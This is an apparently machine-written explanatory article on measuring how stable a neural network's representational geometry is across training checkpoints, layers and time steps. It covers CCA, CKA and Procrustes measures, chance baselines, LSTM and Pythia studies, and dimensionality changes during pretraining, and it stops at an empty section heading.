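# Testing whether a neural network's internal geometry stays stable across training, layers and time steps

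## What stable internal geometry means and how it is tested

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into an output such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Between the input and the output are layers of simple units. Each unit takes on a value for a given input, and the list of values in a layer is that layer's activity pattern for the input. In a layer with 500 units, each input corresponds to a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a set of inputs forms a cloud of points. The distances and angles within the cloud are the layer's representational geometry.

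The idea of internal geometry comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define it by the distances between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli. They show that if the noise is the same in all directions, these distances alone determine how well a downstream decoder could tell any two stimuli apart.

Researchers record the activity of $p$ units on $n$ inputs as a matrix $X$, called the representation, with one row per input and one column per unit. A second matrix $Y$ holds the activity for the same inputs, in the same order, under another condition. Testing for stability means measuring how much of the geometry in $X$ is also present in $Y$.

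### Checkpoints, layers and time steps

The other condition can be a later point in training. Training changes the weights in many small updates, called training steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved along the way. Two checkpoints of one network give $X$ and $Y$ from the same units with different weights. Change between them is called drift, or drift at constant performance if the network's behavior has stayed the same. An early review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), describes how Maithra Raghu and coworkers compared checkpoints of image classifiers this way in 2017 and found that the lower layers settled much earlier than the higher ones.

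Comparing two layers instead keeps the weights fixed and follows the signal through the network. The columns of $X$ and $Y$ usually don't correspond, because unit 7 of one layer has no special relation to unit 7 of the next, and the layers may differ in width. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are a partial exception because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so the coordinates carry over from layer to layer.

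A recurrent network takes in a sequence one element at a time and carries an activity vector, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. The update rule is $h_{t+1}=F(h_t,u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the current input and the weights in $F$ stay the same across steps. Row $i$ of $X$ is the hidden state for sequence $i$ at one time step, and row $i$ of $Y$ is the hidden state for the same sequence some steps later. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the rule maps to itself under a constant input $u$, so $h^*=F(h^*,u)$. If the network has reached a fixed point on every sequence, $Y$ equals $X$ and the representation is as stable as it can be. The geometry can also stay constant while the hidden states keep changing, which is one reason why comparing the dynamics of two networks requires different tools from comparing their states.

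### Units, geometry and fixed probes

A claim that a representation stayed stable can refer to single units, the geometry of the whole population, or the information a particular readout can still extract. Evidence for one kind of stability is often poor evidence for another.

The readout in such experiments is usually a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to read some property from the network's activity $x$ while the network's weights stay fixed. The probe has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and its prediction depends only on $x\cdot w+b$. A positive value might mean "noun", for example, and a negative one "verb". Researchers can train a new probe on a second representation to test whether the property is still linearly readable at all. They can also apply the old $w$ and $b$ unchanged, which is called a fixed probe, to test whether the property is still readable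 along the same direction and with the same offset.

If no unit changes its activity, the geometry and the probe's output cannot change either. If units do change, the geometry and the probe's output can each change or stay the same, in nearly any combination. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that the responses of the units determine the geometry, but many different sets of units produce the same geometry. For example, rotating the whole cloud of points makes each unit's activity a mixture of what several units did before, but preserves every distance between points. Something like this may happen in brains. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier findings that drift within single cortical regions is consistent with such rotations, with neurons changing their tuning while the relations between population states persist.

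A network's internal activity can rotate without changing the network's behavior, provided the next layer changes to match. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for any invertible matrix $A$, if the activity $X$ becomes $XA$ and the next layer's weights $W$ become $A^{-1}W$, the product $XW$ is unchanged. A probe trained before the change isn't adjusted in this way, so it can become less accurate. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) demonstrates this in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step. In its experiment, the weights followed a random walk through settings that all compute the same function, and a decoder fitted to the starting representation rapidly got worse.

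A fixed probe can keep working while the geometry changes a great deal, because points can move any distance at right angles to the probe's weight vector $w$ without changing its output.

### The measures

In the formulas, each column of $X$ and $Y$ has mean zero. Subtracting the means removes any shift of the whole cloud. The vectors $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the patterns of input $i$, and $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $X$.

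Matched cosine similarity compares the two patterns for each input directly and averages over inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores only the length of each pattern, so the columns of $X$ and $Y$ must correspond for it to make sense. Researchers often compute it without subtracting the means, and then a large component common to all inputs can push every cosine towards 1.

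Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) sits at the permissive end. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. The next pair of sums must be uncorrelated with the pair before it, and so on, up to the number of units $p$ in the narrower representation. Mean CCA is the average:

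$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

Some similarity measures are unaffected by any invertible linear change, including stretching one direction a thousandfold. This is a defect when there are few inputs, because a representation with as many independent directions as inputs can match any other representation.

Procrustes similarity permits only rotations and reflections, the matrices $Q$ with $Q^\top Q=I$. It is the fit that remains after the best of them:

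$$\max_{Q}\frac{\langle XQ,\,Y\rangle}{\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the results, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Dividing by the norms removes overall scale. The arccosine of this score is an angle, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) proves that this angle is a true distance. In a series of checkpoints, the drift from the first to the third therefore can't exceed the drift from the first to the second plus the drift from the second to the third. The usual scores based on CCA and CKA lack that guarantee unless they are converted in a similar way.

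The remaining approach never aligns units at all. It starts from the similarity matrix (RSM) of each representation, $K=XX^\top$, an $n\times n$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the patterns for inputs $i$ and $j$. Rotating the cloud leaves this table unchanged. With $L=YY^\top$ for the other representation, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

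$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Like Procrustes similarity, linear CKA ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale, but it weights directions differently. Kornblith and colleagues show that it amounts to CCA with each direction weighted by its variance in both representations. A direction with a tenth of the largest direction's variance in both representations therefore counts a hundredth as much.

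CKA and CCA can also be understood in terms of probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, assign a random target value to each input. They fit the best linear readout of that target from $X$ and another from $Y$, take the inner product of the two sets of predictions, and average over many random targets. If the fit penalizes large readout weights, the normalized average equals linear CKA. If it penalizes large outputs instead, the average equals the mean squared canonical correlation. Because both readouts are fitted anew, a high CKA or CCA score suggests that new probes fitted to $X$ and $Y$ would tend to make similar predictions, but it does not guarantee that an existing probe will still work.

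### Four points by hand

Suppose two units represent four inputs, with A at (1,0), B at (−1,0), C at (0,1) and D at (0,−1). A probe with $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$ separates A from B, giving +1 for A and −1 for B. Three possible changes to this representation are rotating everything by 90 degrees, stretching the first axis threefold, and swapping the patterns of B and C.

| Change | Matched cosine | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Old probe on A and B |
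|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fails: 0 and 0 |
| Stretch first axis ×3 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 | works: +3 and −3 |
| Swap B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | B lands on the boundary: +1 and 0 |

After the rotation, A is at (0,1) and B is at (0,−1). Each pattern is perpendicular to its original position, so the cosines are all 0. The square keeps its shape and size, so the other measures are 1. The old probe projects onto an axis along which A and B no longer differ, but a new probe with $w=(0,1)$ would separate them perfectly.

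Stretching is the reverse case. The patterns keep their directions and the probe works better than before, but the square has become a long thin diamond. CCA does not detect this change, by design. For Procrustes similarity, no rotation improves the match, and the score is $8/(2\sqrt{20})\approx0.89$. For CKA, the dot product of A with itself has gone from 1 to 9 and that of A with B from −1 to −9, while the entries for C and D are unchanged, so the score is $40/(\sqrt{8}\sqrt{328})\approx0.78$. The stretch lowers CKA about twice as much as it lowers Procrustes similarity, though both measures are invariant to the same transformations.

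The swap leaves the set of points unchanged but changes which inputs are assigned to which points. A and B used to be opposite each other and are now at right angles. In CCA, one canonical correlation is still 1, because one direction still separates A and D from B and C, and the other is 0. In CKA, both similarity matrices have 1s on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, but every off-diagonal −1 in one matrix lines up with a 0 in the other. Only the diagonal therefore contributes to the CKA score, which is 0.5.

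The rotation also shows that geometry can stay constant while the hidden states keep changing. If a recurrent network rotated its hidden state by 90 degrees at every time step, CKA between any two time steps would be 1, but none of the four points would be a fixed point, because the rotation leaves only the origin in place.

### Running a test

A test of stability then goes like this.

1. Fix the inputs, and keep their order. Every measure above depends on row $i$ meaning the same input in both matrices.
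2. Record the activity under both conditions, from units chosen in advance (this layer, that position in the sentence).
3. Choose the invariance that matches the question.
4. Compute the measure.
5. Compute it again for several baselines, and judge the score against those.

Most of the disagreement in the literature is about the third step. Raghu and coworkers wanted a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes, because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training itself is sensitive to such changes, since gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, and that invariance to rotation is therefore the better choice. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. CCA is suited to testing whether the same information is available to some linear reader. Procrustes and CKA are suited to comparing distances and angles,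 and the matched cosine to comparing the role of individual units. An existing monitor or steering direction has to be tested with the fixed probe itself. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that choosing an invariance implicitly fixes the family of predictors used to compare the representations.

No experiment can settle the choice of similarity measure, because similarity has no general ground truth. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) therefore evaluates 24 measures on six tests where there are arguments for what the right answer should be. One test checks whether a measure gives lower similarity to layers that are further apart in a network.

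The baselines in the fifth step serve different purposes. Resampling the inputs shows the spread of the score. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) reports this check for repeated samples of 1,000 test inputs. A small spread does not mean the sample is big enough, because repeated samples of that size could give similar scores that are all off in the same direction. Williams and colleagues found that one rotation-invariant distance between image classifiers was still rising with sample size when they had used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

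To estimate the score expected by chance, one keeps $X$ fixed, shuffles the rows of $Y$ so that each input is paired with another input's pattern, and recomputes the score a few hundred times. Two checkpoints of the same network almost always share some structure, so this baseline is easy to beat. Beating it shows that the checkpoints are related, but not how closely.

An untrained network of the same design shows how much similarity the inputs and architecture produce without learning. For example, neighboring layers in a residual network can have similar representations before training because each layer adds little to the residual stream.

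Networks trained from different random seeds, and so from different initial weights, give the most useful baseline for drift. If two checkpoints of one network differ as much as two separately trained networks do, they share only what the task and architecture would have produced anyway. Kornblith and colleagues also used seeds to test the similarity measures themselves. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier and checked, for each layer in one copy, whether the most similar layer in another copy was at the same depth. It was in 99.3 percent of cases with linear CKA, 45.4 percent with linear regression, and 1.4 percent with mean CCA. That result did much to make CKA the standard tool. CCA does not always do this badly, though, since all the measures they tried did reasonably well in transformers.

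### Why 0.9 on its own means little

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline", and the four points show why. There are 24 ways to assign the four inputs to the corners of the square. Eight of them preserve which inputs are opposite each other and score 1 on CKA, and the other 16 score 0.5. A random shuffle therefore scores 0.67 on average and gets a perfect 1 one time in three. The 0.5 after the swap is the lowest score possible, so it should not be read as "half similar".

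For linear CKA the average over all shuffles has an exact form:

$$\frac{\sqrt{R_X R_Y}}{n-1},\qquad R_X=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of $X$ along its principal directions. $R_X$, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions that the activity really uses. For the square it is 2, which gives 2/3 again. What counts is this effective dimension relative to the number of inputs. Fill two layers of 8,192 units with independent random numbers, compare them on 1,024 inputs, and linear CKA comes out at about 0.89, although the layers have nothing in common. Activity in trained networks usually concentrates in far fewer directions. With a participation ratio of 50 in both layers the chance level would be only 0.05, and a score of 0.9 would be strong evidence of a relation.

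A representation can lose information even when there is strong evidence that the versions before and after a change are related. For example, suppose a representation has two directions, with variances 1 and 0.1, and the content of the lower-variance direction is entirely replaced by something unrelated. Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.99, but mean CCA is 0.5, and a probe that used the lower-variance direction now performs at chance.

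Some researchers report CKA as an angle rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes this convention, which divides the angle by 90 degrees and subtracts the result from 1. A linear CKA of 0.9 becomes 0.71 on that scale.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction for chance. They take the 95th percentile $\tau$ of the shuffled scores, including the observed score $s$, and report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.88 if $\tau$ is 0.2, and 0.33 if $\tau$ is 0.85. They applied the correction to the popular claim that language and vision models grow more alike as they get more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure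 that only checks which inputs are nearest neighbors. They concluded that the models' neighborhoods do become more alike, but that the apparent similarity in global geometry was mostly an artifact of size.

That conclusion is now in doubt, so whether global geometry converges across models is an open question. Gröger and colleagues, following earlier practice, had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, for both the real and the shuffled data. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting such a maximum can itself remove a trend, because the maximum's chance level grows with the effective dimension of the layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's features alone. When they instead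 compared layers chosen in advance, either at mid depth or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original sign. When testing stability, it is safer to specify the pair of layers or checkpoints beforehand and report the raw score next to its chance level, so that readers can see which one changed.

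## LSTM language models compared across training and across words

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared the internal representations of recurrent language models across training checkpoints and, with the weights fixed, from word to word. The models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual design for language models before transformers. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and predicts the next word from its hidden state. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. In a stacked LSTM, each layer has its own hidden state, which is also the input to the layer above.

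The comparison across training extended a result on image classifiers from the year before.

### Early layers settle first

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced singular vector CCA, a version of CCA for noisy representations. The method uses singular value decomposition to find the directions of largest variance in each representation, and keeps just enough of them to cover 99 percent of the variance. It then applies CCA to these directions, and the score is the mean of the correlations.

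The cut is there because plain CCA doesn't distinguish useful directions from useless ones. Suppose A has 50 directions, B has the same 50 plus 150 directions of faint noise, and C has the same 50 plus 150 that the network uses. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. After the cut, B has about 50 directions and C still has 200.

All this assumes that low-variance directions don't matter much. Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that networks need few directions. They projected the activity of a 512-unit layer in a CIFAR-10 classifier onto the 25 directions that best matched a second, separately trained network, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. When they kept random units or the most active units instead, they needed far more than 25 to maintain that accuracy.

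They then compared every layer of a convolutional network and a residual network at several points in training with every layer at the end of training. Layers near the input reached their final form first and the layers above followed roughly in order, a pattern known as bottom-up convergence. The very top layers were an exception, probably because the labels constrain their geometry, since the last layer must separate the ten classes regardless of the layers below it.

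The architecture alone should produce some of this order. Each layer computes on the output of the layer below, so it tends to keep changing for as long as that layer does. An untrained first layer also preserves a good deal of information about the image, so it could start closer to its final form than a deep layer does. It would then score high early without having learned quickly.

Freeze training avoids both problems. If the lower layers finish early, further updates to them are wasted, so Raghu and colleagues stopped updating layer $l$ of an $L$-layer network at fraction $l/L$ of the total training time. If every layer needs the same amount of computation, this skips a little under half of the work of computing weight updates. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on new images improved. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it intervenes on training. It shows that the classifier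 did not need whatever the lower layers would have learned after they were frozen, though those layers might well have kept changing if left alone.

### Weighting the correlations

SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction that survives the 99 percent cut. Morcos and colleagues therefore looked at the individual correlations that SVCCA averages. They used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and LSTMs trained on two standard text collections, the Penn Treebank (about a million words, mostly newspaper articles) and WikiText-2 (about two million words of Wikipedia). For each network, they computed all the canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end. Many of the correlations were still low when performance reached its final level, and they kept changing well after that.

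Morcos and colleagues tested whether the directions that settled early in training stayed settled. They compared a layer at an early checkpoint with the same layer halfway through training, picked out the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest, and followed both groups through the other checkpoints. The 100 most correlated directions remained stable to the end of training, while the 100 least correlated soon became uncorrelated with what they had been. The two groups had to differ at the halfway checkpoint, because it was used to sort them, but the difference at the other checkpoints is a real finding.

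Morcos and colleagues called the settled directions signal and the unsettled ones noise. Their experiment doesn't show that the unsettled directions are noise, because they did not remove them from a trained LSTM to see whether its predictions got worse. A direction could keep changing and still be useful if the layers above adjust to it, as can happen when representations drift at constant performance.

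Their remedy was projection-weighted CCA, which replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. Let $v_i$ be the $i$-th weighted sum of units that CCA finds in $X$, written as a list of $n$ values and scaled to length 1. Let $z_j$ be column $j$ of $X$, the activity of unit $j$ on the $n$ inputs. The distance is

$$d(X,Y)=1-\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k\tilde\alpha_k},\qquad \tilde\alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle v_i,z_j\rangle|$$

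A direction gets a large weight $\alpha_i$ if it accounts for much of the activity of many units. In the earlier example, a representation has two directions, of variance 1 and 0.1, and unrelated content replaces the weaker one. If each direction is a single unit, the weights are about 0.76 and 0.24. The similarity is then 0.76, compared with 0.5 for mean CCA and 0.99 for linear CKA.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial pairs of representations with a known amount of shared signal. Each representation had 200 units and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 dimensions carried the shared signal, and the rest held weak, unrelated noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated what the pair had in common. SVCCA did better, and projection weighting was largely unaffected.

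The weights depend only on $X$, so the distance from $X$ to $Y$ generally differs from the distance from $Y$ to $X$. They also depend on how the activity is spread over individual units. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the measure therefore loses the invariance to linear maps that was the reason for using CCA, and even the invariance to rotation. They also show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns the measure into ordinary linear regression, with the score equal to the fraction of the variance in $X$ that $Y$ can predict.

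### LSTMs across training

Morcos and colleagues used the new measure to compare each LSTM layer during training with its own final state. Lower layers again converged before higher ones, in shallow LSTMs trained on both collections of text and in a deeper one trained on WikiText-2. Layer 1 reached its final state before layer 2, and layer 2 before layer 3, according to Google Research's summary for a wider audience, *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018).

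The order in these networks is probably real, although in the deeper LSTM the plain mean gave a noticeably different picture and obscured it. A result that appears only under a particular weighting could be a product of that weighting, but the order also appeared, with more noise, under cosine and Euclidean distance, which don't involve canonical correlations. Raghu and colleagues had also seen it with SVCCA in a stacked LSTM on the Penn Treebank.

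Lower layers do not always settle first, however. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million words of Wikipedia and found that the lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. They suggest the amount of data as the reason. They compared checkpoints from the end of each pass through the text, and one pass contains more words than 200 passes through the Penn Treebank, so any early lead by the lower layer could have ended before the first checkpoint. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a model with only two layers can show little about the order in which layers settle.

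As a baseline, Saphra and Lopez also compared their LSTM during training with another LSTM at the end of its training that differed only in its initial weights. SVCCA similarity rose to a maximum of about 0.64.

A single curve per layer can also hide differences within the layer, whose parts can settle at different times, apparently depending on how much context they need. Saphra and Lopez trained separate taggers, small LSTMs that predict a property of the next word instead of the word itself, and measured how similar the language model's layers were to them at each stage of training. The recurrent layers came to resemble the part-of-speech tagger most closely, and did so early. Their similarity to a tagger that predicts which Wikipedia article a word comes from was the slowest to stabilize and the lowest, consistently below even their similarity to a tagger trained on shuffled article labels.

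### LSTMs across words

For the comparison across time steps, Morcos and colleagues began with a toy network whose update rule just rotates the hidden state, much like the rotating square in the previous section. They started it from 1,000 random states, gave it no input, and compared each time step with the last. Cosine and Euclidean distance found little similarity between time steps. CCA recognized all of them as equivalent, as it must, because a rotation is an invertible linear map. It still did so after they added a nonlinear term:

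$$h_{t+1}=W_{\text{rot}}h_t+\alpha\,\sigma(W_{\text{rand}}h_t)+b$$

Here $W_{\text{rot}}$ is a random rotation, $W_{\text{rand}}$ is a matrix of random numbers, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps each value to between 0 and 1, and $b$ is a constant offset. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the nonlinear term. CCA still detected the similarity with $\alpha$ as high as 100.

They then ran each LSTM language model over a long text and sorted the hidden states into 20 matrices by position. The first matrix holds the states at words 0, 20, 40 and so on, the second those at words 1, 21, 41, and the last those at words 19, 39, 59. Row $i$ of every matrix comes from the same stretch of 20 words. They compared each matrix with the last one and were surprised to find little similarity, even with CCA, until late in the stretch. They concluded that the hidden state varies nonlinearly from step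 to step.

The time step and the current word change together, so the test can't separate their effects. Row $i$ represents the same stretch of text in both matrices, but different words in it. If a network's hidden state depended only on the current word, its geometry would be perfectly stable, since each word would produce the same state wherever it occurred. But the test would pair the state for "the" with the state for "bank", and CCA would be near chance for words far enough apart.

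A low CCA score also does not show that the change is nonlinear. Each new word brings in information that the old state did not contain, so no map, linear or not, could fully predict the new state from the old one. A purely linear network can produce the same kind of curve. If the hidden state rotates and shrinks to 0.9 of its length at each step, while fresh random input restores the lost variance, every canonical correlation between two states $k$ steps apart is $0.9^k$. The correlation with the final state is then 0.14 nineteen steps before the end of the stretch, 0.59 five steps before and 0.90 one step before, so the similarity appears only late. The stretches are also arbitrary cuts from running text, so "late" mostly means "few words away from the comparison point".

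Because new words might be responsible, Morcos and colleagues ran a control in which they fed the network the same input 20 times in a row, so that the hidden state could change only through the recurrent dynamics. They varied how much ordinary text came before the repetition, from 1 percent of the full text upwards. After little text, the 20 states were highly similar by CCA but not by cosine or Euclidean distance. A linear map could therefore undo most of the change between states, which suggests that the dynamics were close to linear. After a lot of text, the CCA distance was markedly larger. They interpret this to mean that how nonlinear the dynamics are depends on the network's history as well as its weights.

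The control separates the effect of new words from the effect of the recurrent dynamics, and for short histories it reverses the first impression. The result for long histories is harder to interpret. Hidden states computed from little text may differ from one another along only a few directions, which would make them easier to match linearly. The same word repeated 20 times is also nothing like the LSTM's training text. One could avoid that problem by keeping ordinary text and comparing only positions where the current word is the same. Working-memory tasks would also avoid it, because the input can stay blank during a delay while researchers test a decoder from one time step on another.

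### When there are too few inputs

All the CCA results above need many more inputs than units. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a representation has at least as many units as inputs, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map can't say anything about it. The proof is short. Let $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows and $p\ge n$ columns, with all rows linearly independent. Add $p-n$ further independent rows to each, which makes them square and invertible, and call the results $X'$ and $Y'$. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible and satisfies $XA=Y$. A measure $s$ that ignores such maps must give

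$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

for any third representation $Z$. Every such $X$ therefore gets the same score, whether it comes from a trained network or from a random number generator.

The correlation expected by chance falls gradually as inputs are added. For two unrelated layers of $p$ random units compared on $n$ inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation is $p/(n-1)$ on average. With 500 units and 50,000 words, this is 0.01, or correlations of about 0.1. If the same words are split evenly across 20 time steps, each comparison has only 2,500 words, and the chance level rises to 0.2, or correlations of about 0.45.

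Too few inputs make CCA scores too high, so they can't explain why Morcos and colleagues found so little similarity between time steps in ordinary text. They could, however, have inflated the high similarity in the repeated-input control, and a score for shuffled rows would show how much of that similarity is chance. For image classifiers, the risk depends on which layers are compared. When Raghu and colleagues compared a convolutional layer with itself, they counted every position in every image as a separate input, which gives far more inputs than units. To compare different layers, they had to count every position as a separate unit instead, so the units can easily outnumber the images.

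In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on convolutional networks, SVCCA found the right layer only 9.9 percent of the time and projection-weighted CCA 11.1 percent, far below linear CKA. But in transformers that translate English into German, projection-weighted CCA scored between 87 and 96 percent, depending on where in each layer the activity was recorded, and linear CKA between 74 and 96 percent. CCA's poor reputation comes largely from image classifiers, so it isn't enough reason to dismiss the LSTM results.

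### Whether the order holds in transformers

In transformers, the earliest layers seem to settle early, but the evidence that layers settle in strict order from bottom to top is mixed. Most of that evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training.

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, compared each layer of five Pythia models during training with its own final state. The models ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They applied linear CKA to what each layer adds to the residual stream, so that earlier layers' contributions were not counted again. Earlier layers converged faster at every size, but the gap between early and late layers was smaller in larger models. A fifth of the way through training, the largest model's average CKA with its final state was about 0.8 in its feed-forward layers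 and 0.7 in its attention layers, and nearly all its layers had stabilized. The two smallest models were at about 0.5, and their later layers reached their final form only towards the end of training.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, also studied layer convergence, but with a different measure. They run a model over a text and build a dictionary of activity patterns for each layer, adding a pattern whenever the existing entries can't reconstruct it well enough. They label each entry with the word and passage that produced it. The similarity of two layers is the number of labels their dictionaries share divided by the number of distinct labels in the two dictionaries combined. In a layer-matching test on the language model GPT-2 small, this measure was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for linear CKA and 50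 percent for SVCCA. They report that it also reproduces what Raghu and colleagues found about layer convergence during training.

The middle layers fit the order less well. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia-410M from the first training step to the last. The earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase, while the middle layers changed the most, more than the top layers. Skean and colleagues measured properties of each layer, such as how widely the words of a passage spread out in activity space, rather than its similarity to its final state. A layer could keep the same spread while its geometry changed, so this is indirect evidence about convergence.

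Dimensionality gives yet another order in which layers settle. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks roughly how many dimensions each layer uses across 32 combinations of task and model size. In all 32, the number fell most in the layers nearest the output. After the model had learned the task, the last layer stayed compressed while the middle layers expanded again. At least by this measure, then, the last layer settled before the middle layers did. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that, in larger language models, dimensionality goes through the same sequence of changes at every depth.

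When a model counts as settled also depends on the measure. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares Pythia with Mamba, a partly recurrent language model. Pythia's representations already matched Mamba's after 5,000 training steps, about 4 percent of the total, when compared by CKA and by which inputs are nearest neighbors. Measures of how evenly the activity spreads over the available directions stabilized only at about 25 percent of training.

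## Changes in dimensionality during language model pretraining

During pretraining, a language model's loss (its error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word) falls almost steadily, but the number of directions its activity uses can rise as well as fall. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* tracked this number across checkpoints of two families of open models, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion), and found that it fell, rose and then fell again.

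At each checkpoint, they ran about 15,000 passages of web text through the model. For each passage, they kept only the last layer's hidden state at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. They then summarized the spread of these states with two numbers.

### Effective rank and the decay rate

Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the hidden states along their $i$-th principal direction, and $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ its share of the total. The effective rank is

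$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where the sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 4. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.94, so the effective rank is about 2.6. The participation ratio of the same four shares is 1.9, because it squares them and so gives more weight to the largest.

The decay rate $\alpha$ describes how fast the variances shrink from largest to smallest, assuming $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. If 1,000 directions follow this law exactly, the effective rank is about 180 for $\alpha=1$ and about 5 for $\alpha=2$. A high decay rate therefore means a low effective rank, and the two numbers provide mostly the same information.

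The researchers call their effective rank RankMe, but Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, points out that the original RankMe uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances if the data are centered. Using singular values gives 3.6 instead of 2.6 in the example. The gap can be much larger in real models. Halfway up the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, where one direction carries 99.5 percent of the variance, Wang got 1.06 with variances and 120 with singular values, out of a possible 1,024. Numbers from different papers are comparable only if the formula and the layer are the same.

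Neither formula depends on which input is where. The square of four inputs used earlier to compare similarity measures has an effective rank of 2. Rotating the square makes the old probe fail, and swapping two neighboring inputs halves CKA, but both changes leave the effective rank at 2. Stretching the first axis threefold lowers it to 1.4, even though this only helps the probe.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

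In the first phase, "warmup", the effective rank collapses while the training schedule raises the learning rate. Early checkpoints produce repetitive text that ignores its context. In the second phase, "entropy-seeking", the effective rank grows two- to threefold. In the third, "compression-seeking", variance concentrates in the dominant directions again. The cycle can repeat, as in OLMo-2 7B, which showed further expansion and compression late in its training on about four trillion tokens.

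The collapse and recovery are robust. The researchers found the same sequence with other texts, passage lengths and sample sizes. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports that in three Pythia models the rank on seven sets of test prompts fell by 50 to 90 percent within the first 32 to 256 training steps and then partly recovered. That work used singular values, so the pattern doesn't depend on the formula used to measure dimensionality. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the participation ratio among the tokens of a single document and also found an early fall and a later rise in Pythia-1.4B.

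The late compression is less consistent across measures. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much information hidden states carry about the input tokens. In OLMo-2 7B, this information increased and then slowly decreased, but the late decrease was weak or absent in models below 7 billion parameters. In contrast, the effective rank fell late in training in Pythia models of every size. The two results are compatible because variance can concentrate in fewer directions without any loss of information.

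### Links to memorization and question answering

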